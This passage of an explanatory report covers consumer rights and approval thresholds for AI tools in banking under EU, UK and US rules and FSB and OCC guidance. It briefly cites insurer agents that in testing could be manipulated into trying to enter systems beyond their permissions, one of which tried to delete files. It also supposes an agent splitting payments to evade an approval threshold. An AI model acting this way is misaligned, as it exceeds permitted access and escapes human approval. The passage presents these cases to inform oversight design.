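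On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with Parliament can begin once it has a position too, White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament had none by 25 October, Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Two of its committees had published a joint draft report in June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). For now, the bank has to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

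### Explanation and review under the Consumer Credit Directive

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18 requires a thorough creditworthiness assessment in the interest of the consumer before the lender grants credit. If the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer has a right to human intervention, which the directive divides into three parts:

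- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision
- the chance to express their own point of view to the lender
- a review of both the assessment and the decision, if they request one

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than Article 22. The bank cannot avoid it by showing that an officer made the decision, and the applicant does not need to prove how strongly the officer relied on the score. The right also does not depend on the AI Act's risk classes. Tool E, which summarises loan files, processes personal data automatically as part of the assessment. An applicant could therefore ask what part the summary played, even if the provider had kept tool E out of the high-risk category.

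When the bank rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the bank must also say so and explain the consumer's right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Under Article 18(6), the bank may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who agrees with the original assessment must therefore refuse again, even if they feel sorry for the applicant. The applicant's best argument is usually that the bank had the facts wrong, because Article 18(3) requires relevant and accurate information, verified where appropriate. The assessment also may not rely only on credit history, use social networks as an external source, or use sensitive data such as health information.

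Article 18 does not say who must carry out the review or how quickly. The officer who refused the loan could look briefly at the same information again and confirm the refusal. It would be hard to call this a review, so a bank that wants to avoid a dispute should give the file to a different officer, along with anything the applicant has sent in.

Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, so the right is about two weeks old in countries that met the deadline. The content of those laws matters because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. This helps applicants in countries that are late, but it does not replace the missing law. Muller, in slides on the German draft bill, noted that it included all the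 directive's obligations on creditworthiness assessments but left the duty to explain credit decisions unspecified. A German bank would then have to work out how detailed an explanation should be. Dun & Bradstreet Austria is the obvious model, although that judgment interprets the GDPR rather than the directive.

Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. In practice, the three overlap so much that a bank would be wise to write one explanation that satisfies them all.

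### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to a second assessment.

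The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide one. The Consumer Credit Directive already does so for the €15,000 loan, so Article 86 adds little there. It matters more for mortgages, because the older Mortgage Credit Directive requires the bank to tell a refused consumer if the decision was automated but gives no similar right to an explanation. Article 86 also matters for life and health insurance.

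The starting date is not entirely clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems under Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then. The exemption for older systems may delay it further for applicants whom tool A assesses.

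### Refusals because of money-laundering checks

A bank may also turn a customer away because its software flags possible money laundering. From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will let banks use automated processes and AI for such decisions under certain conditions. Any decision to refuse or end a business relationship, refuse an occasional transaction, or change how closely the bank checks a customer must be subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity, where an explanation could warn a criminal.

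Unlike the GDPR, this rule does not require the customer to ask for human intervention, and it covers companies because it refers to customers in general. If the bank's software wrongly linked the furniture maker to a sanctioned supplier, the company could demand an explanation that it could not get under Article 22.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A lender may now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, including the lender's own legitimate interests, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

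The UK Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and requires firms to consider how far profiling determined the result. A British bank whose officers accept tool A's refusals without meaningful review would therefore have to provide the safeguards, but would not usually be breaching a prohibition. This removes one reason to keep a reviewer just for show. A British applicant may also deal with a person only after being refused, and only if they ask.

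In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine decided. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a consumer, and must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer how to request them. Regulation B explicitly excludes failure to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason, but "income too short in duration to verify" could be sufficient if it was the actual reason.

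In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. If a lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal based on a model, it cannot lawfully use the model for credit decisions. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as its priorities changed, but the duty to give reasons remains because it is in the statute and the regulation. Federal law does not give applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

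Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required lenders that use high-risk AI to explain adverse decisions, let consumers correct wrong data and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, then turned to a narrower replacement planned to start in January 2027. The 2024 text is therefore a poor basis for a lender's procedures.

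Unlike the EU's consumer and data protection rights, Regulation B also protects companies. A small business with revenue of up to $1 million gets much the same notice as a consumer. A larger one can usually get written reasons if it asks within 60 days.

### Two refused applicants

Suppose the person who moved their salary to the bank six months ago applies for the €15,000 loan in December 2026, in a member state that has transposed the directive. Tool A estimates an 11% chance of default. The officer refuses the loan two minutes after opening the result. The bank tells the applicant the same day, in a message that mentions the automated assessment and the right to contest it.

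The applicant asks for an explanation and learns that the missing salary payments counted against them. They send 18 months of statements from their old bank. A second officer corrects the income, runs the score again and gets 5%, then decides whether the applicant can afford the loan. The officer may still refuse, for example because the statements also show another debt, but the decision is now based on accurate information.

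If the bank ignored the request, the applicant could use the GDPR to demand a copy of their personal data, which the bank must normally provide within a month, and to have errors corrected. The GDPR would also let them complain to the data protection authority that the officer's two-minute review did not count as a decision, and the authority would then want to know what the officer looked at.

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the furniture maker that was refused credit because of the invented lawsuit in tool B's memo cannot invoke Article 22 or demand its data. The company is also not a consumer, and tool B is not high-risk. Its main right is still to have its rating decision explained under the Capital Requirements Regulation.

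| Demand | Consumer refused through tool A | Company refused through tool B |
|---|---|---|
| To know that software was involved | Yes, the bank must say so with the refusal | No |
| An explanation | Yes, including the logic of the automated processing | Yes, of the rating decision, in writing on request |
| To put their case to a person | Yes | No |
| A review | Yes, on request | Only if the bank offers one |
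| A copy of the data and correction of errors | Yes | No, except that the owner can ask about their own data |
| Protection against refusal by software alone | Yes, with exceptions | No |

A company may be in a stronger position in practice than in law, because business customers often have an account manager to call and the bank wants to keep good clients. Someone applying for a loan on their phone may have no one to call, which is part of the reason to give them a legal right to reach a person.

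### Sole traders and guarantors

The table's two columns do not fit everyone. A baker who trades under their own name and borrows €15,000 for an oven is a natural person, so the GDPR protects them. But the Consumer Credit Directive does not, because it covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. Article 86 of the AI Act could help if the tool that scored the baker is high-risk, which is uncertain for sole traders. If the same baker borrows €15,000 for a home kitchen, they get every right in the consumer column. The bank may use the same data and model for both loans, so giving the baker the same explanation and review each time would be simpler and fairer.

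An owner who guarantees a company's loan has not applied for credit, but the bank may have examined their personal finances. They can ask for that data and correct it. It is less clear whether Article 22 protects them. If the credit committee refuses nearly every company whose owner has a poor personal score, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the score is a decision. But the company bears the direct loss, so a court would also have to accept that the refusal significantly affects the owner. An owner who lives off the business would have a strong case. A bank that feeds owners' personal scores into tool B should therefore be prepared to explain those scores to the owners.

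## When must a person approve before the firm acts?

EU law settles whether a person must approve a bank's decision beforehand in only a few cases, such as most refusals of consumer credit, the grades from an internal ratings-based (IRB) model and, from July 2027, refusals because of money-laundering checks. In most other cases the bank can choose, usually by setting approval thresholds. An approval threshold is a stated condition, such as a loan size or a risk score, above which a named person must approve before the firm acts.

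Suppose the bank let tool A, the consumer loan score, grant loans of up to €5,000 by itself and sent larger ones to an officer. The officer would be in the loop above €5,000 and at best on the loop below it. The threshold would therefore determine how many loans the bank pays out without a person reviewing them first.

Supervisors often explain what an approval threshold should depend on, but they rarely give a number. The European Banking Authority's lending guidelines, for example, call for quantitative limits and routes for escalating difficult cases, but let each bank set the amounts.

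### The Financial Stability Board's triggers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, published 12 recommended practices for AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that four concern governance across the whole organisation and eight concern managing AI throughout its life. The tenth practice is to keep human supervision proportionate to each application's risks, complexity and autonomy. All 12 are voluntary, and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may not need to apply them as fully.

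The FSB is more specific about AI agents, which can carry out several steps without a person. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Such a trigger can determine whether a tool is an agent or a decision-support tool. If the treasury let tool D place small orders itself but had it ask a dealer about large ones, the tool would be an agent for small orders and a decision-support tool for large ones.

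The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives more detail on possible triggers. Its suggested controls on agents include human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value, though it specifies no amounts. A firm can also require approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, or keep the agent out of the payment system so that a person has to execute each payment. For AI in general, a low confidence score can prompt a person to step in.

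Under the same draft, a firm can change how it oversees a tool as the tool's performance changes. After poor test results, it may add human review or limit the tool to lower-risk work until the concerns ease. If tool A began to underestimate defaults among self-employed applicants, the bank could send all of their applications to an officer until it had refitted the model. If the bank never revisited the threshold it set at launch, it would miss this problem.

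In its June draft, the FSB suggested adapting human-resources controls so that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea from the final guidance in October and instead asked firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Banks commonly give a new loan officer a low lending limit and raise it as the officer gains experience, but raising an agent's approval threshold in the same way is riskier. A thousand correct payments of €200 are weak evidence of how an agent will handle an unusual payment of €200,000, whereas an employee would probably notice that the large payment was different and ask about it.

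The case studies also show that a threshold in euros can miss actions with no transaction value. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. A rule requiring approval above €10,000 would not have stopped either action, but a list of forbidden actions might have.

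Another case study in the June draft comes from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of UK authorities and firms that writes scenarios for firms to rehearse. In one of them, an attacker uses AI to get around a firm's internal controls, creates staff accounts and makes unauthorised transactions. Requiring two people to authorise a transaction gives no protection if the attacker controls both accounts, so an approval rule depends on the bank's checks on who is approving.

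A person can also withhold approval from a whole tool, which affects every case the tool would have handled. The draft describes a bank that postponed further deployment of a machine-learning model because of adverse results and the model's complexity, and kept using its existing non-AI model.

### Should supervisors prescribe thresholds?

Banking associations from several countries, including the United States, Germany and Spain, commented on the draft (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. It opposed turning the practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements, and asked the FSB to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral.

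The worry is reasonable even though the practices are voluntary. The law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together expectations that major regulators already share (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). An examiner who has read that some firms require two people to authorise large payments may well ask a bank why it requires only one.

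GFMA has the stronger argument about amounts. A limit of €50,000 would apply to nearly every company loan at a large bank and hardly any consumer loans at a small one. Its case is weaker if it also objects to having any written threshold. A bank that cannot state when its staff must approve an output cannot check whether they did, and writing the rule down takes little effort.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than case-by-case approval. A senior manager who answers for tool A's results has a reason to fix a fault that affects thousands of applicants, which an officer approving one loan at a time may never notice. But accountability mostly works after the event and does not stop a wrong payment from going out, so a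 bank also needs case-by-case approval for actions that are hard to undo.

### The OCC looks at consequences and delegated authority

*Super Intelligence* (2026), a 4 November bulletin from the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 excludes.

The framework creates no duties for banks. The OCC does not expect them to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may draw on it and should adjust their work to how material the AI use is and to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists credit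 decisions, payments and market activities among the uses the framework covers, so examiners could apply it to the American equivalents of tools B and D.

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. Stricter controls may include more direct human oversight and less autonomy for the tool. When a bank classifies a use by risk, it may consider the potential consequences, how much authority it has given the system ("transfer of agency") and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

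The same reasoning can change how we rank the invented bank's tools. Tool B, the language model that drafts credit memos, is technically the most impressive, but a committee must approve the loan before the company gets any money. Suppose the bank replaced tool C with a fixed rule that cut a customer's overdraft whenever their balance fell by 30%. A programmer could write that rule in an afternoon, yet it would have more authority than tool B, and a customer's rent payment could be rejected before anyone at the bank knew.

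Counting human oversight when classifying a tool's risk can be circular. A bank might rate tool B as low-risk because a committee reviews its memos, then conclude that the committee needs to review them only lightly because the tool is low-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act avoid this problem because, under them, having a human reviewer cannot take a tool out of the high-risk category. A US bank could avoid it by first rating each tool as if its output took effect without review, then using that rating to decide how much review the tool needs.

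Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls are one of the framework's sixteen components. The OCC groups the components into six pillars and places these controls in two of them, as a way to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions and as part of deciding who monitors a system and answers for it. The distinction is useful to a bank writing approval rules because the dealer who approves tool D's trades can stop individual bad orders, but someone else has to notice if the dealer approves every order.

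The framework also includes a method, which the OCC calls illustrative, for sorting uses into risk tiers. Because banks do not have to adopt it, a bank and its examiner may rank the same tool differently. The bank will be better able to defend its ranking if it has recorded the reasons for it.

The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

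### Where EU law prescribes the limits

EU law leaves firms much less choice when software trades by itself. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which sets organisational requirements for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, lists controls that a firm must apply to each order before it reaches the market:

- a price collar, which blocks or cancels an order priced outside a set range
- a maximum value for an order
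- a maximum volume for an order
- a maximum number of messages to a trading venue

The firm must set these figures, but it can decide what they are. It also needs a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues.

Under these rules, a person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm can send an order that a control has blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

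In lending, a person usually has to approve a decision before it takes effect. In algorithmic trading, orders go out unless a control blocks them, and a person steps in to make exceptions. Speed explains most of the difference. A loan applicant can wait an hour for an officer, but an algorithm could send hundreds of orders before a dealer had read the first. Faulty orders can also disrupt prices for the rest of the market, which is a reason not to let each firm's appetite for risk determine when a person must approve.

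Automatic limits can also miss errors, because they test only what their designers thought to measure. If a bank places an order to buy a bond it meant to sell, the order can have a sensible price and a modest size, and it would pass all four controls. A dealer who knows why the bank is trading has a better chance of catching the mistake.

These rules don't cover Tool D as long as the dealer works out and places the orders. The treasury could still adopt a similar control, such as having its order system block any order above €20 million until a second dealer confirms it.

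### Working out a threshold

A bank can estimate where review starts to pay for itself. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real bank.

Reviewing one recommendation costs €40. The tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and each uncaught error costs the firm 40% of the exposure (the amount at stake). Reviewers also wrongly override 1% of sound recommendations, which costs 2% of the exposure each time, mostly in lost interest.

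Call the exposure E and the share of errors that reviewers catch d. On average, a review then saves 0.02 × d × 0.40 × E. It costs €40 plus 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.02 × E for the wrong overrides. Review pays when the saving is larger than the cost, which is when:

E > 40 ÷ (0.008d − 0.000196)

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Exposure above which review pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | about €10,500 |
| 25% | about €22,000 |
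| 10% | about €66,000 |
| 5% | about €196,000 |
| under about 2.5% | never |

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 loans of €15,000 each, the tool makes 20 errors, and each uncaught error costs the bank €6,000. If officers catch half the errors, they save the bank €60,000. Reviewing the loans costs €40,000 and wrongly overriding the tool costs nearly €3,000, so the bank gains about €17,000 from the reviews. If officers catch only a tenth of the errors, they save €12,000 for the same cost, and the bank loses about €31,000.

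The result depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of the tool's errors that officers catch. A bank probably knows less about this rate than about the other figures, such as the hourly cost of an officer's time, because a missed error looks like any other approved case until the borrower defaults. A bank could measure the rate by planting known errors in test files, and researchers have measured it in experiments.

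The detection rate also depends on the threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold from €66,000 to €10,500 without hiring anyone, the same officers must review many more loans and spend less time on each. At a staff cost of €50 an hour, a €40 review lasts 48 minutes. An officer who gets through 200 cases a day spends 2.4 minutes on each, at a cost of €2. The bank can hardly assume that an officer working at that pace still catches half the errors.

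Loan size is also a crude way to choose cases for review if the tool's errors cluster. Suppose one applicant in nine has a short account history, and the tool is wrong about 10% of these applicants but only 1% of the others. The overall error rate is still 2%. If officers catch half the errors, review saves more than it costs on loans above about €2,000 for applicants with a short history and above about €22,000 for everyone else. With a single threshold of €10,500, officers would review many safe loans and skip small, doubtful ones. This is a practical argument for the FSB's risk-based triggers.

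### Why the sum cannot settle a legal duty

A €40 review of a €2,000 loan saves the bank less than €8, even if officers catch half the errors, so on cost alone the bank should leave the decision to the software. But Article 22 of the GDPR has no minimum amount, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month.

The sum includes only the bank's money. When tool A wrongly refuses someone a loan for a new boiler, the bank loses some interest and the applicant may go without heating. Adding a figure for the applicant's loss would lower the threshold and make the estimate fairer. But the bank still could not use the estimate to decide whether the applicant has the right under Article 22, because that right does not depend on whether human involvement is worth its cost.

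Article 14 of the AI Act seems more compatible with this kind of reasoning, since it requires oversight of a high-risk system to match the system's risks. But the bank's own losses are not among those risks, so a threshold based on loan size does not measure the risks Article 14 covers.

The calculation and the law also tend to call for review of different cases. Large losses come mainly from loans the bank should not have granted, so the calculation favors reviewing large approvals. Data protection law is mainly a problem for refusals, including refusals of very small loans. Once a bank has met its legal duties, it can use the calculation to decide how much review to add. For the five tools, the result might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

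| Tool | When a person must approve | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: scores consumer loans | Every refusal; every loan above €22,000, or above €2,000 if the account history is short | Article 22 for refusals, the bank's losses for the rest |
| B: drafts company credit memos | Every loan, by the credit committee | Few cases, large amounts |
| C: warns of trouble among borrowers | Before the bank cuts or freezes anyone's credit | The warning then affects a customer |
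| D: recommends trades | Every order; a second dealer above €20 million | A completed trade is expensive to reverse |
| E: summarises loan files | Before a refusal that relies on the summary, after checking the source documents | The summary may omit the deciding fact |

### How staff get around a threshold

A threshold gives people a reason to get the result on the side that suits them. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, using about 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. Officers entered the applicant's data, a model calculated a rating, and the bank granted or refused the loan depending on whether the rating met a threshold. The officers had no discretion over the result, but they could change the data and rerun the model, and their pay depended partly on how much they lent. The bank's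 system recorded each attempt.

The researchers compared applications whose first rating was just above or just below the cut-off. These applicants should be nearly identical, so the cut-off probably explains any sudden difference in how officers treated them. Officers made more rating attempts when the first rating fell just short. When the bank changed its cut-off, the pattern changed with it.

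Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that loans with more rating attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that some officers were adjusting the data to get the loan through. Officers can also re-enter data for honest reasons, such as a mistyped salary or another payslip from the applicant. But if all the changes were honest corrections, the final rating should be at least as reliable as a first-attempt rating.

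The evidence comes from one bank, with a conventional rating model and officers who earned more by lending more. The cut-off also decided whether the applicant got the loan, not whether a second person had to review the application. But the incentive is similar if getting approval means a day's delay and a question from a manager. An officer with a monthly target and an applicant at 5.1% may be tempted to look for a version of the data that gives 4.9%.

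A threshold based on size is even easier to avoid. A €12,000 loan can be split into two €6,000 loans made a week apart. Software may do the same without any intention to deceive. An agent instructed to settle invoices quickly, but to wait for approval on payments above €10,000, might split a payment to satisfy both instructions. This would be one way of interpreting a goal unexpectedly, which the FSB's final guidance warns agents may do, according to The Express Tribune.

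To make the threshold harder to evade, the bank can apply it to the total that one customer borrows, or one supplier receives, over a month. It can also store every version of an application and require a reason and a document for each change after the first score. Analysts can then check whether an unusual number of cases fall just below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is €10,500 and 40 loans a month fall between €10,000 and €10,500 but only five between €10,500 and €11,000, someone should ask why. The cluster may be innocent because customers like round numbers, so a sudden shift in loan amounts after the bank moves its threshold is better evidence than a cluster alone.

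Random checks below the threshold are probably the most useful addition. If an officer reviews one in twenty small loans, chosen by software after the application is final, staff can no longer be sure that keeping a loan under the threshold avoids review. The checks also let the bank estimate the tool's error rate on small loans, which it needs to recalculate the threshold.

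## What must the reviewer know about the case and the tool's limits?

Approval thresholds help only if reviewers catch a fair share of the tool's errors. To catch one, a loan officer usually has to know something the score does not show, such as that a payslip contradicts it or that the tool works badly for that kind of customer. The payslip is in the file, but the officer has to learn about the tool's weaknesses from whoever tested it. That information passes through several documents before it reaches the officer, and at each step someone can leave out the part the officer needs.

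### What the provider must tell the bank

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk tool to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". A complete account of a credit model's weaknesses will probably be long, so the provider has to choose what to put first. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an official online copy of the amended provision, lists the minimum contents. The table shows the items that matter most to a reviewer, with invented entries for tool A, the consumer loan score.

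| Required content | Possible entry for tool A |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Scores applications for consumer loans of up to €50,000 |
| Accuracy, the metrics behind it, and circumstances that may affect it | Of the applicants with an estimate of about 4%, 4.3% defaulted within a year. Estimates are too low when unemployment rises quickly |
| Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger fundamental rights | Officers who refuse every red application unread will turn away recent immigrants who could repay |
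| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | The tool wrongly marks good borrowers red twice as often if their account history is under a year |
| Specifications for the input data, "when appropriate" | 24 months of current-account history, including the account that receives the salary |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The percentage is the chance of default within one year, not over the life of the loan |
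| Human oversight measures | The screen displays the payslips beside the score |

The instructions must also cover matters such as maintenance, logs and any changes to the tool that the provider planned in advance.

Article 13 does not prescribe a particular accuracy metric, and a badly chosen one can mislead. If 5% of borrowers default, a tool that predicts repayment for everyone will be right 95% of the time but identify no defaulters. The table's comparison of estimated and actual defaults is more useful to an officer because it shows how far to trust an estimate of 4%.

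The words "when appropriate" give the provider some discretion over what to report about groups. For a credit score, it is hard to think of a case where reporting such results would be inappropriate, since the risk of discrimination is one reason the Act classifies these tools as high-risk. But a provider that finds an embarrassing difference between groups could use the wording to justify leaving it out.

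Article 13 also requires the provider to inform only the deployer, which is a company. A vendor could comply by sending an 80-page file to the bank's purchasing department. The bank is then responsible for getting the relevant pages to its loan officers. The Act doesn't explain how, but the bank would struggle to argue that its overseers were competent under Article 26 if they had never heard of a weakness that the vendor disclosed.

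### What stays in the technical documentation

The provider must also write technical documentation, mainly for the authorities that check the tool. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which cover much more than the instructions for use. The provider must describe what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how staff selected and cleaned it, and what they assumed about the people on whom firms will use the tool. The provider must also include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and explain why the performance metrics suit the tool.

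Knowing what the training data leaves out would help a reviewer. Tool A learned from loans that the bank granted, so its data contains no outcomes for applicants the bank refused. If the bank had always refused people on probation in a new job, the data cannot show how often such people repay. An officer who knew this would give less weight to the score of an applicant on probation. The technical documentation should cover this gap because it has to describe how the provider selected the data, but the instructions may omit it if the provider considers it inappropriate there.

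Annex IV also calls for the tool's accuracy for specific groups, without repeating the words "when appropriate", though the annex as a whole applies only as far as it is relevant to the system. A vendor could therefore record a weakness in its Annex IV documentation that its customers might never read, since Article 13 entitles them only to the instructions. A bank that buys a credit score should ask for the group results in its contract. With tool A, the bank holds both documents, but its modelling team may file the results where no loan officer will look.

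The provider must also assess in this documentation which oversight measures the tool needs, including technical measures to help interpret its output. If the provider planned to give officers only a red or green light, it would have to consider here whether that was enough.

### Permitted uses in the OCC framework

The AI Act's documents concentrate on how a tool works and how well. The OCC's framework for examiners adds what the tool is allowed to do. According to Morrison Foerster, the component "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" covers several things that a bank may document before deployment and after a material change:

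- what the system is and is not designed to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access, and which actions it could take
- the circumstances that may require human review or suspension

The bank's inventory of AI systems may then link these boundaries to an owner and monitoring arrangements. The OCC lists the component first among its sixteen and treats a clearly defined, documented purpose as the starting point of effective risk management.

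The phrase "who or what" matters because other software can start a language model. Suppose a programmer connected tool C, which flags borrowers in trouble, to tool B, which drafts credit memos on companies. Tool B would write a memo on every company that tool C flagged, although the bank had tested tool B only on new applications. Article 13 has no separate item for who or what can start a tool. The OCC component does not mention error rates, which the framework leaves to its components on testing and performance monitoring. A bank that wants a useful record should draw on both Article 13 and the OCC component.

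### A limits record for tool B

Article 13 does not apply to tool B because it is not high-risk, but the credit committee still needs to know when to distrust a memo. The essentials fit on one page. All the details below are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Memo tool 2.3, with the language model fixed since 1 September 2026 |
| Permitted use | Drafting a memo and recommendation on a limited company that applies for a loan of €50,000 to €5 million. The credit committee decides |
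| Uses not permitted | Assessing people, including guarantors; setting interest rates; monitoring existing loans |
| Excluded borrowers | Sole traders; companies with fewer than two years of accounts; banks and insurers |
| Who may start it | Credit analysts who have completed the training. No other software |
| Input | Two years of accounts and the business plan. No news, court records or account movements |
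| Data cut-off | The date of the latest accounts. The language model's training data ends in December 2025 |
| Tested error rate | 14 of 200 memos contained a material error: six wrong figures, five omissions and three statements without a source |
| Too little tested | Construction companies (10 of the 200 memos) |
| Escalate to the head of credit risk | Accounts more than 12 months old; a figure that the analyst cannot trace; a recommendation to lend to a company in either of the two worst grades |
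| Suspend the tool | Six or more material errors in the monthly sample of 30 memos |
| Owner and review date | Head of company lending; 1 June 2027, or before any change of version |

Excluding people also helps keep tool B out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the bank's other materials must be consistent with this exclusion, so a training slide showing an analyst using tool B to examine an owner's mortgage would undermine the record.

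Tool B has two data cut-offs, and analysts could easily confuse them. The accounts show the company on one date, and the language model's training data ends on another. The memo's information about the furniture market in general may therefore be out of date even if the accounts are new.

The test found 14 errors in 200 memos, or 7%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The result for construction companies is even less reliable because it rests on only ten memos. If one in four memos on such companies contained a material error, a sample of ten would still contain none about one time in eighteen. The record therefore lists construction as too little tested, whatever the results for those ten memos.

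The suspension rule also needs to account for chance. If the true error rate is 7%, a monthly sample of 30 will contain about two errors on average. A rule that suspended the tool at four errors would interrupt work roughly every six months by chance. Six or more errors would occur by chance in only about one month in sixty, so a count that high is a much better sign that something has changed.

A vendor may offer its own test results in place of the bank's, but these are a poor substitute if the vendor's other customers lend to different companies. The OCC (2026) makes the related point that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another that uses a model for a different purpose, though its general guidance on models excludes language models.

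### What the reviewer needs for one case

The limits record describes the tool in general, and an analyst with a file open needs to know which of the limits matter today. Take the furniture maker whose biggest customer, a retailer that bought 40% of its output, closed last month. The company has asked for €400,000. The analyst's screen could include:

- **Source documents.** The accounts and business plan are open beside the memo, and every figure in the memo links to its page.
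- **The output and its uncertainty.** Tool B recommends lending, but it recommended refusal in two of five repeat runs on the same documents.
- **Missing data.** The business plan contains no cash forecast for next year.
- **Relevant limits.** The accounts are 11 months old, and the bank requires escalation at 12.
- **Facts outside the tool's input.** Tool B used no news, court records or account movements. A blank field asks what the analyst knows from elsewhere about the company's customers.

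The software can list the sources that tool B did not use, which gives the analyst a reason to check them. It cannot list a fact that nobody gave it, such as the retailer's closure.

A language model's uncertainty is difficult to display. The model will produce a percentage if asked how sure it is, but the bank should not present that number as an error rate unless it has compared such percentages with actual results. Running the model several times on the same case is a rough alternative that reveals an unstable recommendation, but five memos that agree may all omit the same information.

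The bank should display only the limits that apply to the case. If every screen carries the same dozen warnings, analysts will probably stop reading them within a week.

A similar screen for tool A could have prevented the mistaken refusal of the applicant who had moved their salary to the bank six months earlier. If the screen had shown "salary found in 6 of 24 months", the officer would have known what to ask for before refusing the loan.

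### Why a score alone is not enough

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a lending process in which a bank uses credit bureau scores as inputs to its own traffic-light model. The bank immediately approves or rejects the clear cases, and risk analysts review the financial data in the unclear ones. The analysts can improve on the model's rating only because they have that data.

Suppose the tool correctly estimates a 4% chance of default for each of 100 applicants, so about four of them would default. An officer who sees only that number cannot tell the applicants apart. If the officer refuses ten of them, those ten will include 0.4 future defaulters on average, the same as if the officer had chosen at random.

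Suppose the officer now has the full files, which show that ten of the applicants have just lost their jobs. The tool's data doesn't include this. If 22% of these ten would default and 2% of the other 90 would, the expected total is still four. By refusing these ten, the officer avoids 2.2 defaults on average, more than five times as many as by refusing ten applicants without the files.

In terms of probability, the officer's opinion adds information only if:

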